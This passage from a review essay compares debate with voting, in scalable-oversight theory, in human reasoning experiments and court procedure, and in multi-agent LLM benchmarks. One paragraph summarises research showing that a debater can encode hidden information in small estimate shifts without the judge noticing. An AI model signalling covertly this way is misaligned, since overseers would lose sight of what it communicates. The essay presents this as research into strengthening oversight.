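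If Alice is honest and all ten subclaims are true, Bob may still give the same reply. She then bets that he is too low and gains 0.1 every time. This gives her only a slight advantage over the liar, which shrinks to about one part in a thousand if the argument has three such levels. Alice does much better if the conclusion needs support from most of nine papers and six support it. Bob can deny the conclusion only by claiming that at least two of the six are wrong, so he must give at least one of them a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and Alice can bet on that one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *stable* if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can't have a large effect on its conclusion.

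The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, including true ones, because it can't distinguish these from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safer error. It particularly affects mathematical proofs, which one bad step can ruin, so they suggest having a computer check the proofs and debating only the less exact claims. An honest Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend. Bob may need far more computing power than Alice, because the bound on his effort contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims this is about a billion, so the theory suits arguments that split into only a few subclaims at a time. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the current authors found and repaired.

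### Spot checks and the role of the opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be unsound or fail to support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by picking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one would overturn it, and a random pick might catch her only one time in fifty. The rules let Bob object that an argument like this is too sensitive, and Alice then loses at once.

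Each paper may need an argument of its own, so the chances at each level multiply. With five levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1-in-1,024 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 3,000 debates would have a 95 per cent chance. Checking everything would mean examining 99⁵ small claims, or about 9.5 billion. This guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, unlike in the earlier protocol, where Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's.

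Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if the only way to learn what people would judge is to ask them. If the answer depends on many steps all being right, and nobody can see where the error is, the rules of debate can't make it easy to find.

In this protocol, Bob works out how sensitive Alice's argument is and then checks part of it at random. An impartial auditor could do this as well, because Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad and his contribution doesn't depend on disagreeing with Alice. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) goes further by replacing the two debaters with a single one. According to Li and colleagues, its guarantees cover computations whose result stays the same even if some human judgements are wrong, and those where the judgements have a special algebraic structure. This is awkward for the general account, because much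 of the benefit comes from checking robust arguments in the cases where the theory handles limited debaters best. An opponent's special knowledge matters most where someone can find the flaw.

### Learning to win, and what else a winner can do

Training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. Most of this theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will respond. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that they must learn this from verdicts alone, without seeing the correct answers. In one constructed case, debaters who each play well for themselves can be wrong on half of all questions, while two who cooperate are wrong at most once.

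Mistakes by the judge do disproportionate damage in this setting. Another of their examples has only two possible rules to learn. If the judge never errs, cooperating debaters can expect to give fewer than nine wrong answers, however long they continue. Lechner and colleagues show that if the judge errs in about 100 of 300 debates, the debaters may have to expect at least 150 wrong answers whatever they do, which is no better than guessing. They also think AI systems will probably surpass people mainly by having learned facts that people haven't, rather than by solving harder computational problems. If so, theorems about PSPACE may not describe the advantage those systems will have.

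Even a debater who wins honestly has to choose what to say. In the footbridge debate, Bob might be able to win by pointing out either the wrong unit in line 23 or an equally real mistake by a supplier he wants to discredit. The verdict would be the same, but the second choice would also change the councillor's opinion of the supplier. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom in doubly-efficient debate, where the judge accepts any estimate that is close enough. A debater can shift its estimates slightly up or down without losing, and the pattern of shifts can convey information about something other than the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking for persistent deviations over several rounds, which narrows this freedom but doesn't remove it and gives the judge more work.

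### The judge's last step

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would need to connect these theorems to a real system. One way is a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as combining theoretical and empirical evidence. They hope prover-estimator debate will contribute to the theoretical part, but say the sketch leaves many other problems to solve, including systematic errors in human judgements.

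Those errors matter so much because the theorems treat people's judgements on the smallest questions as the standard of correctness, so even a protocol that works perfectly delivers whatever answer those judgements imply. If the judge in the sum example misreads 50 as 57, Alice's false total stands, even though the ten steps before that were correct. Having several judges vote could remove occasional slips like this. A mistake that most people share is worse, because a dishonest debater can try to steer the argument towards it. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about *belief bias*, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. They suggest selecting better judges, training them, or identifying the questions that people can't judge reliably.

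Breaking an argument into small pieces doesn't always make the last step easy, either. In one honest argument from the physics debates, the largest disagreement left at the end was over whether a claim was almost certain or 96 per cent likely. Barnes and Christiano say that judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to ask. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for people giving varied answers to the same question, but leave open whether their results would hold if the judge were wrong about some questions. It takes experiments to find out how accurate judges are in practice and what debaters learn when training rewards them for winning.

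## The view that debate suits human minds and human preferences

In the theory of judged debate, human psychology is mainly a source of error at the last step, when a person judges the debate. The human-specific account uses psychology to explain why debate works, or seems to. The two versions of this account differ about people as well as machines, since only the cognitive version implies that argument makes people's answers more accurate.

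### Reasoning as a tool for persuasion

People do badly on simple logical problems, which is odd if reasoning exists to improve our beliefs. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to convince others and evaluating other people's arguments. They developed this *argumentative theory* further in a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*.

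The theory starts from the problem that people depend on what others tell them, but a speaker may gain by misleading them. A listener who believed only trusted speakers would be fairly safe but would reject many true claims. If the speaker gives reasons, the listener can check whether the claim follows from what they already believe and, if it does, accept it without trusting the speaker.

A skill that evolved for this exchange should work differently in speakers and listeners. Speakers want to convince, so they should look for arguments that support their own view. They can also start with a weak argument, because they can offer a better one if the listener objects. Listeners risk being misled, so they should examine what they hear more carefully. Someone reasoning alone then has a speaker's bias and no listener to correct it, so they will tend to collect reasons for whatever they thought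 of first. When people who disagree reason together and all want the truth, each can catch mistakes the others miss.

### The four-card problem

The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Solvers must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

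The correct answer is E and 7, though many people choose E and 4. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to be paired with even numbers too. About one person in ten gets this right working alone.

People's first choice seems to be whichever cards the rule mentions. If the rule says that a vowel never goes with an even number, they still choose E and 4, which is now correct. According to Mercier and Sperber, people then use reasoning to justify that choice. But people can look for counterexamples when they have a motive to. In one experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, the rule attributed a trait to every member of a group. When the trait was unflattering and the participants belonged to the group, more than half chose the right cards. In every other condition, fewer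 than 20 per cent did. The logic was equally hard in all conditions, so limited mental capacity doesn't easily explain the difference.

In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the card problem to students working alone or in groups of five or six. Nine per cent of the individuals solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the groups. A vote would have done badly, since most people start with the wrong answer. Even if groups always recognised the right answer when a member had it, that wouldn't explain the result, because if each student had a 9 per cent chance of solving the problem, only 43 per cent of groups of six would include someone who solved it. This calculation is rough because few students worked alone, but it suggests that some groups worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start. Mercier and Sperber report that this happens in many group experiments, when several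 people are each partly right and the group keeps the correct parts.

They also reject the idea that people simply try harder in groups. Groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would allow, and even generous pay mostly fails to improve people's reasoning on problems like this one.

Conversation may not be necessary, though. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced face-to-face discussion with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting interests. The participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups and applied what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to the pooling of information and to feedback about payoffs. Money alone rarely helps with the card problem, but a person who loses money on a wrong card learns that something is wrong with their answer, as they would from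 an objection.

### Arguments or confidence

In a series of experiments reported in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether groups adopt the right answer because the person who has it sounds the most certain. They first gave 42 students in Paris three trick questions. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the student has to give the price of the ball. The right answer is five cents, but ten is tempting. The students then read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how sure that person had been. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched to it in 18 of 40 cases. Students with the right answer who read an argument for a wrong one switched in none of 35 cases.

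In a second puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people think they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But if she is, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her, so the answer is yes either way. Of 166 people who gave the wrong answer online, 65 changed their minds after reading a single argument. Those who had been most confident were no less likely to change their minds. The experimenters then altered the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer valid, and it persuaded only one of 26 people.

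When Swiss students tried the Linda puzzle alone, 22 per cent got it right. After they discussed it in small groups, 63 per cent did. In eleven groups, at least one member had already solved it, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single student convinced everyone else, although the others had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three more groups reached the right answer even though no member had it at the start.

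Ten-year-olds in France behaved similarly on two arithmetic problems. When at least one child in a group already had the right answer, 14 of 15 discussions ended with it. On a third problem, about a stamp collector's profit from a series of trades, only 8 of 13 such discussions did, and the children's confidence predicted the outcome about as well as whether they were right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that children who understood this problem found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

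A speaker's reputation may also matter less than expected. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments from sources they strongly trusted or strongly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect their judgments. Under the theory, reputation can influence how much effort people put into understanding an argument, as long as they then judge it by its quality.

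These experiments support the claim that people can recognise good arguments, at least where the answer can be demonstrated. But they don't distinguish the cognitive version from the general account. The card and marriage puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check, like the counterexample to Euler's conjecture, so a colleague's solution could help any limited reasoner. The cognitive version needs evidence that people judge the same argument differently depending on whether they think it is their own.

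### Meeting one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested for this with 237 people online, who answered five logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. The participants then saw each problem again, together with an answer and an argument from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the experimenters told participants that they had originally given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's.

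Afterwards, 53 per cent of the participants said they had noticed the switch, and the experimenters left them out of the main analysis. Of the 108 who remained, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They were also better than chance at telling arguments for wrong answers from arguments for right ones. Among those who had argued for a wrong answer, 66 per cent rejected their argument, compared with 41 per cent of those who had argued for the right one.

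A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether people simply do better the second time they see a problem. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. They abandoned only 17 per cent of their wrong answers and 13 per cent of their right ones, so writing an argument hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants then saw their own arguments presented as a stranger's. Those who didn't notice rejected 69 per cent of the arguments for wrong answers and 43 per cent of those for right ones.

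Excluding the half who noticed the trick is a problem, because people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice it. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the study, suggests that some of the others may not have been paying much attention. A participant who kept whatever answer the screen attributed to them would count as having rejected their own argument. But inattention alone would not explain why these participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

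The design also changed two things at once. Participants considered only their own answer when they wrote their arguments, but they also saw a rival answer when they reread them. Comparing two answers may help people judge arguments, regardless of who wrote them. A cleaner test would show people the same two answers and truthfully tell half of them which argument was theirs. Until someone runs that comparison, the experiment is good evidence that people accept their own weak arguments, but weaker evidence that they do so because the arguments are their own.

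### Disputes about the theory

The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that groups often make poor decisions and can talk themselves into disasters or into more extreme versions of what they already believed. Mercier and Sperber reply that this usually happens when the members agreed from the start. Each member then adds another reason for the shared view, and nobody has a motive to test it. They predict good results only when members really disagree, and admit that even then strategy and the wish to save face can spoil the results. A committee with a hierarchy to protect may therefore get little of the benefit that students got on the card problem.

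A harder case for the theory is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used nearly identical methods and reached opposite conclusions. Each side rated the study it disagreed with as much more poorly conducted. The participants' task was to evaluate, yet they seem to have shown the one-sidedness that the theory attributes to speakers. Mercier and Sperber answer that the participants already had opinions, so they were producing arguments against an unwelcome conclusion. That may be right, but it makes it hard to tell in advance whether someone will be evaluating arguments or producing them. Whether a rejection looks like careful listening or self-defence depends on whether the rejected argument was bad or good. The theory makes firmer predictions about puzzles with a demonstrable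 answer than about questions such as capital punishment, where people can always find another flaw.

Discussion can also spread mistakes. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, children did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier point out that the problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which the children had presumably never learned. The best arguments available to them may have favoured the wrong answer. Judges in AI debates could have the same problem whenever the true answer depends on a concept they don't know.

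Other critics question the evolutionary story. Jonathan Evans suggested that reasoning may have started in argument and later come to help people think for themselves. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning may have more than one function but maintain that argument is the main one. The value of debate doesn't depend much on who is right. If people examine others' arguments more severely than their own, an opponent will be useful to them whether the habit came from evolution, schooling or pride.

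### The wish to be heard

The preference version starts from what people think of a procedure. In the classic experiments, from the 1970s, Thibaut and Walker compared how people reacted to adversarial and inquisitorial court hearings. In one study, students played rival companies in a business game, and a mock court then tried some of them for spying on a competitor. The students found the adversarial hearing fairer and more satisfying whether the court cleared them or found them guilty.

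Familiarity doesn't seem to explain this preference. Thibaut and Walker repeated some of their experiments in France and Germany, where judges take a larger part in the investigation. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, writes that experimental subjects invariably preferred adversarial procedure, whichever system they were used to. "Invariably" is too strong, since Kwok Leung and Allan Lind reported in 1986 that American students preferred adversarial procedure while Chinese students in Hong Kong had no clear preference.

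Thibaut and Walker thought that people want control over the evidence because it gives them some influence over the result. If so, the preference should disappear when nothing they say can change the decision. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990, in an experiment where students received a target for how much work to do. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target. Others could give it only afterwards, when it could make no difference, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, which fits Thibaut and Walker's explanation. But students who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Their opinions could not have improved the decision, so at least part of the value people place on *voice*, the chance to state one's case, has nothing to do with accuracy.

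People who have been heard may therefore trust a verdict more than it deserves. But the experiment involved people affected by a decision, and an AI debate usually has no such party. The judge in the footbridge debate, for example, isn't asking to be heard. These findings apply to AI only if people also enjoy watching a fair contest, or feel that a system that considered both sides has treated their question properly.

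### Whether adversarial hearings find the facts

People's liking for adversarial hearings would be harmless if the hearings were also more accurate. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four experiments comparing how well the two systems find facts, including one by Thibaut and colleagues in 1972. Thibaut and colleagues led some decision makers to expect a particular verdict before they heard the evidence. The expectation influenced them less when two opposing advocates presented the facts than when one person presented all of them.

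Opposition may also affect how hard people look for evidence. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, a 1973 experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker, law students playing lawyers could keep buying facts about a case, and the experimenters controlled how many favoured each side. Lawyers who represented a client and met mostly unfavourable facts searched harder than lawyers working for the court. Defenders of adversarial procedure hope for this diligence, but it also meant that the decision maker could hear a more evenly balanced set of facts than the case contained. If three quarters of the facts favour one side, extra searching by the other can make the case look close.

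Michael Block and colleagues (2000) ran mock disputes in which one party had a reason to hide a fact that should have decided the case. Inquisitorial hearings uncovered the fact more often when only the guilty party knew about it, but adversarial hearings did better when the opponent had some related information. An opponent with that information knows what to ask about, while one without it may be no more useful than a neutral questioner and has less reason to be fair.

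Mathematical models give similarly mixed results. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model an adversarial court as comparing the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and an inquisitorial court as averaging a neutral sample. Suppose five estimates of the damage a company caused are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16 million dollars. The midpoint of the extremes is 9 million, and the average of all five is 6 million. If 16 is a freak result, the average is the better guide. But if the evidence is spread evenly across a range with definite limits, the extremes can locate the centre of that range more precisely than the average. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither system is better in every case.

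Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* is more favourable to opposition. In its model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if an arbitrator who investigates alone is on average as well informed as the two parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. If a seller who keeps careful delivery records can't produce one, the arbitrator can count this against the seller. An arbitrator who searches alone and finds nothing learns less. But in Fluet and Lanzi's model in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, each party tries to convince the court that the other has withheld something, and this makes verdicts worse without suitable safeguards.

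The parties in these models act on calculated self-interest, not on feelings about fairness. When opposition helps them, it does so because of who has information and who has a reason to reveal it, which supports the general account. The experiments don't support the extreme preference version, which holds that adversarial procedure only pleases people. But they also don't show that people like the procedure more when it is more accurate. People seem to like adversarial hearings about equally whether or not the opponent has any relevant information.

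### How an AI system could acquire these traits

AI systems did not evolve to win arguments or to want to be heard, but they could acquire similar traits from people, through the text they learn from or the human ratings that developers later use to train them. Both routes are conjectures based on how developers build language models.

People write a lot of one-sided text. In an opinion column, the writer states a view and then supports it, and in a hostile reply, another writer looks for the flaws. A model trained to continue such text could learn to follow a claim with reasons for it, and to criticise an argument labelled as somebody else's. It might then behave like the participants who rejected their own arguments, without the evolutionary history in Mercier and Sperber's theory.

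A model trained on human writing might not inherit the human habit of defending one's own views, though. Human writing also includes proofs, corrections and authors' lists of their own mistakes. And developers who train a model on checkable answers reward it for finding errors in its own work, which could weaken any such habit it had picked up from opinion columns.

The preference for a fair hearing could affect AI training through human ratings. Suppose two AI-written reports on the footbridge reach the same wrong conclusion, but one only states it and the other first gives the case for and against. Raters who like to see both sides heard may give the second a higher score, and a model trained on those scores will learn to present both sides whether or not doing so changed its conclusion. Wen and colleagues have shown that training on human approval can raise approval without making answers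 more correct, but they did not test whether presenting both sides has this effect.

Tests of debate on today's models are hard to interpret. If debate helps a language model, the reason might be that opposition helps any limited reasoner, or that the model has inherited the human weakness that debate corrects. Higher ratings from people for the debated answers wouldn't settle the question, since they may reflect a human preference for debate.

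### Predictions for a reasoner unlike us

Suppose a program checks footbridge calculations. It has learned nothing from human writing or ratings, judges every argument by the same standard regardless of who wrote it, and has no wish to be heard. According to the cognitive version of the view, having a copy of itself attack its work would help this program no more than spending the same time rechecking it. People would gain more from an opponent, who would examine the flaws they had excused in their own work.

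Mercier and Sperber made a related remark about AI in 2011. They noted that reasoning programs typically produced arguments without back-and-forth between two agents. They took the dialogue-like form of human thought as a sign that it had evolved for arguing with others. Those programs were very different from language models, so the remark is better read as a prediction about designed reasoners than as evidence about current ones.

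The preference version predicts that debate would make neither people nor the program more accurate if information and effort were held equal. People would still call the debated verdict fairer, while the program would have no preference. The puzzle experiments already count against this version as a complete account of debate, because arguments made people in them more accurate, not just more content. The version remains plausible for questions without a demonstrable answer, where satisfaction may be all that anyone can measure. The general account predicts that an opponent could help the program as well as people whenever a calculation was too long to check in full.

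Part of the argumentative theory would also apply to reasoners that aren't human. Mercier and Sperber argue that a group works efficiently when each member looks for the case for one solution and the others test it, because nobody then has to examine every solution alone. This is a division of labour like the one among Kitcher's chemists. The theory treats difficulty in playing both parts as peculiar to people. In experiments where people had to guess a rule behind sets of numbers, fewer than one in ten managed to test their own guess by trying to prove it wrong, even when told to. More of them tried when they thought the guess was someone else's. The cognitive version is therefore compatible with debate being useful to machines. It differs from other versions in predicting that relabelling an argument as an opponent's, while changing nothing else, will improve a person's judgement of it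 and leave an unbiased reasoner's judgement the same.

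## The view that independent answers do most of the work

Supporters of the independent-answers view agree that groups often beat individuals, but they doubt that arguing is the reason. They think most of the apparent benefit of debate, among both humans and machines, comes from collecting independent answers. For example, a program might gain from asking a copy of itself for its own answer, even if it gained nothing from having the copy attack its work.

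### What a vote can do without discussion

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. His *jury theorem* concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is right. Each member has the same chance $p$ of choosing correctly, and $p$ is more than one half. The members also err independently, so learning that one of them is wrong tells us nothing about the others. Under these conditions, a majority of three or more is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number $n$ of voters, that chance is

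$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Suppose five engineers separately judge whether the footbridge calculation is sound, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With nine engineers the figure is 90 per cent, and with twenty-five it is 98 per cent, although none of them has read anyone else's reasoning. The theorem also works in reverse. If each engineer were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five would be right 32 per cent of the time.

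Shared errors weaken the effect. Suppose all the engineers learned from the same textbook, and a mistake in it makes them all wrong about one bridge in five. On the other bridges, each is right 87.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each engineer is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right only 79 per cent of the time, and adding engineers can't raise that above 80 per cent. As with the ambiguity decomposition for averages, adding people who make the same mistake doesn't help.

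Copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, like engineers who learned from the same textbook. *Debate or Vote* proves that when there are several possible answers, a large vote will find the right one as long as it is the most likely. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong. Voting among copies therefore removes the model's occasional mistakes but not its habitual ones, and discussion would have to correct some of those to improve on a large vote.

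### What happens in a multi-agent debate

Multi-agent debate adds rounds of reading and revising between the first answers and the vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran a typical version with ten copies of one model. Each copy gave an answer, its reasoning, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A program shortened the reasoning to roughly a hundred words, and each copy then saw the other nine replies, with the most confident first. If the final vote was tied, the answer with the highest total confidence won.

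Other versions differ mainly in which answers each model sees. A model may see only a few of the others' answers, or a central model may read them all and write a new one.

### Why the exchange might change nothing on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li argue that the exchange adds nothing on average. They represent each agent's belief as, in effect, an urn of balls with one colour for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer equals that colour's share of the urn. After reading the group's answers, including its own, the agent adds a ball of the matching colour for each one. Formally, the urn is a Dirichlet distribution and adding the balls is a Bayesian update.

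Suppose an agent has $A$ balls, of which a share $p$ have the colour of the right answer. It reads $m$ answers, and on average each of them is right with the same probability $p$. It can expect to add $mp$ balls of the right colour, so its expected new share is

$$\frac{pA + pm}{A + m} = p.$$

The agents' belief in the right answer is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected value after each round equals its value before the round. An individual debate can still raise or lower that belief. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true of identical copies that all read one another.

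For example, three agents might each start with three right balls and two wrong ones, and so be 60 per cent confident in the right answer. Each agent answers once and then reads all three answers.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

Weighting each belief by its probability gives 60 per cent again. A vote on the first answers would be right 64.8 per cent of the time, but a vote after the exchange would be right only 64.2 per cent, because the chance results of the first round now affect all three agents.

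These agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a wrong answer with no proof adds one ball, just as a right answer with a clear proof does. The result isn't surprising given that assumption. The theorem describes what will happen if language models treat one another's answers as votes, and only experiments can show whether they do.

Choi and his co-authors compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. They used five copies of a small model and tried nine versions of debate. These are the average scores across all seven sets:

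| Model | One agent | Best version of debate | Vote on the first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote did better even though it used only the five answers that each debate started with. Debate still won on some subjects. With Qwen, the best version of debate scored 81.6 per cent on medical questions, against 79.4 for the vote. But on arithmetic the vote scored 99 per cent, while a debate in which every agent read all the others scored 76 per cent after two rounds of exchange and 67 after three. A single agent scored 81. The theorem doesn't predict a fall that large, so the exchange seems to have made the answers worse there.

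They also tried freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was right, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8 to 82.9 per cent, well above the vote. This requires an answer key, and a perfect checker would improve any method that produces many answers. More practical rules, such as having agents keep an answer that matched the previous majority, only brought debate up to about the level of the vote.

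### Why the exchange might help after all

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that, under their assumptions, a debate is more likely to end with the right answer than a vote on the agents' first answers. In their model, each question has a correct interpretation that the agents can't observe directly. An agent treats every reply as evidence about that interpretation, and a reply that fits one interpretation much better than another counts for more.

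Suppose an agent thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the correct reading of a problem is the right one, and then sees four replies. Three give the wrong answer with vague reasons, and each is 1.5 times as likely to come from someone with the wrong reading. The fourth gives the right answer with a full derivation that is twenty times as likely to come from someone with the correct reading. The agent's odds on the correct reading were 1 to 3, and they become

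$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{20}{1.5^3} \approx 2,$$

which is a probability of about 66 per cent. If an agent in the urn model started with one right ball and three wrong ones, it would add one right ball and three wrong ones and stay at 25 per cent.

The two theorems differ on whether a right answer has more influence than a wrong one. Hu and colleagues assume that at least one agent begins with an answer that fits the correct interpretation better than any other. They call this a seed of correct reasoning, and the agents can recognise which interpretation it supports. The theorem in *Debate or Vote* gives right answers no such advantage. But a seed may not be enough to change an agent's mind, because the reasons for it must be good enough to outweigh the wrong answers. If the right answer in the example had been only 1.1 times as likely to come from someone with the correct reading, the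 agent's belief would have fallen from 25 to 10 per cent.

Hu and colleagues also assume that the replies are independent once the interpretation is fixed. They admit this assumption may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. Copying is hard to rule out after the first round, because by then every agent has read the others' answers. An agent that treats three copied answers as three separate pieces of evidence will become too confident.

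Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the theorems are compatible and apply to different situations. Discussion among similar agents with similar information changes nothing on average, but it helps when one agent has a clearly better answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a related result by extending the urn model so that each agent privately criticises what it has read. If that criticism favours the truth even slightly, belief in the right answer rises from round to round. This nearly restates the question, because it means that debate helps agents who can tell good arguments from bad ones.

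Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model evaluate answers to questions, and compared a vote with a debate of up to ten rounds. Debate scored higher in 15 of 22 combinations of model and question set, and the vote in six. The largest gain for debate was about four percentage points. The largest loss was nearly eight, when Llama's score on a set of reasoning problems fell from 81.8 to 74.0 per cent. On one question set, most groups were unanimous after two rounds of debate, either all right or all wrong. The debates could also use many times as many answers as the votes, so even the gains don't show that debate was a better use of that effort.

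### Tests with equal effort

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with alternatives that allowed the same number of attempts. In all three conditions, ten copies of a model answered a question and revised twice, and the process ended with a vote. In one condition the copies read one another's answers, and in another each saw only its own previous answer. In the third, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect. The problems were word problems with awkwardly large numbers and difficult multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and accounting.

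| Problems | Model | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Multiple choice | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

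Revising alone beat debate in every row, although neither of the Llama differences was statistically significant. Debate also required processing 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. With Qwen on the mathematics problems, reading unrelated reasoning worked better than reading reasoning about the problem. Shortening the arguments may have handicapped debate, because a hundred words of a long calculation can leave out the step that would have convinced the other debaters.

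*Beyond Symmetric Agents* compared debate with voting across 23 small models, with nine answers on each side. Debate averaged 91.2 per cent on school mathematics and voting 91.0. On academic questions debate scored 76.5 and voting 76.8, and on common-sense questions debate scored 78.3 and voting 80.6. Nearly all of debate's improvement over a single answer came from the first exchange. The paper also reports a fault that could affect other studies. Long transcripts used up all the text some models could handle, which left no room for a final answer, and the scoring program marked the missing answers as wrong. In one comparison, correcting this reduced the gap between debate and voting from 1.84 points in voting's favour to 0.06.

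The strongest result for debate in that study came from teams of different models. When most of a team began with the wrong answer, mixed teams ended with the right one 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of identical models. Overall, agents corrected wrong answers about twice as often as they abandoned right ones. But eighty mixed teams of three scored about one point lower on average than votes among nine separate answers from the same models.

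These results fit together because a wrong majority among three answers is often due to chance. If every answer has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, two or three of the first three answers will be wrong 35 per cent of the time. Collecting six more answers and voting again on all nine would overturn 49 per cent of those wrong majorities without any discussion. So when a team overturns many wrong majorities, its members may not have persuaded one another of anything that a larger vote would have missed. The difference between mixed and identical teams suggests that varied errors help, but voting can also benefit from that variety. Debate did slightly better than voting in some larger mixed teams, and in one of those comparisons, on academic questions, its lead of 2.8 points was statistically significant.

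Yoa and colleagues compared a vote among seven answers with a debate among three agents. Across three sets of mathematics problems and two models, the vote scored higher in four comparisons, debate scored higher in one, and they tied in one. Debate used more than twice as much text in all six. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) limited every method to 960 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Across four pairings of a model with a set of questions, voting scored highest in two, debate in one, and a single answer in one. Each debater's opening statement could have only 192 tokens, which may explain why debate scored 61 per cent on school mathematics with Llama, while a single answer scored 81 per cent.

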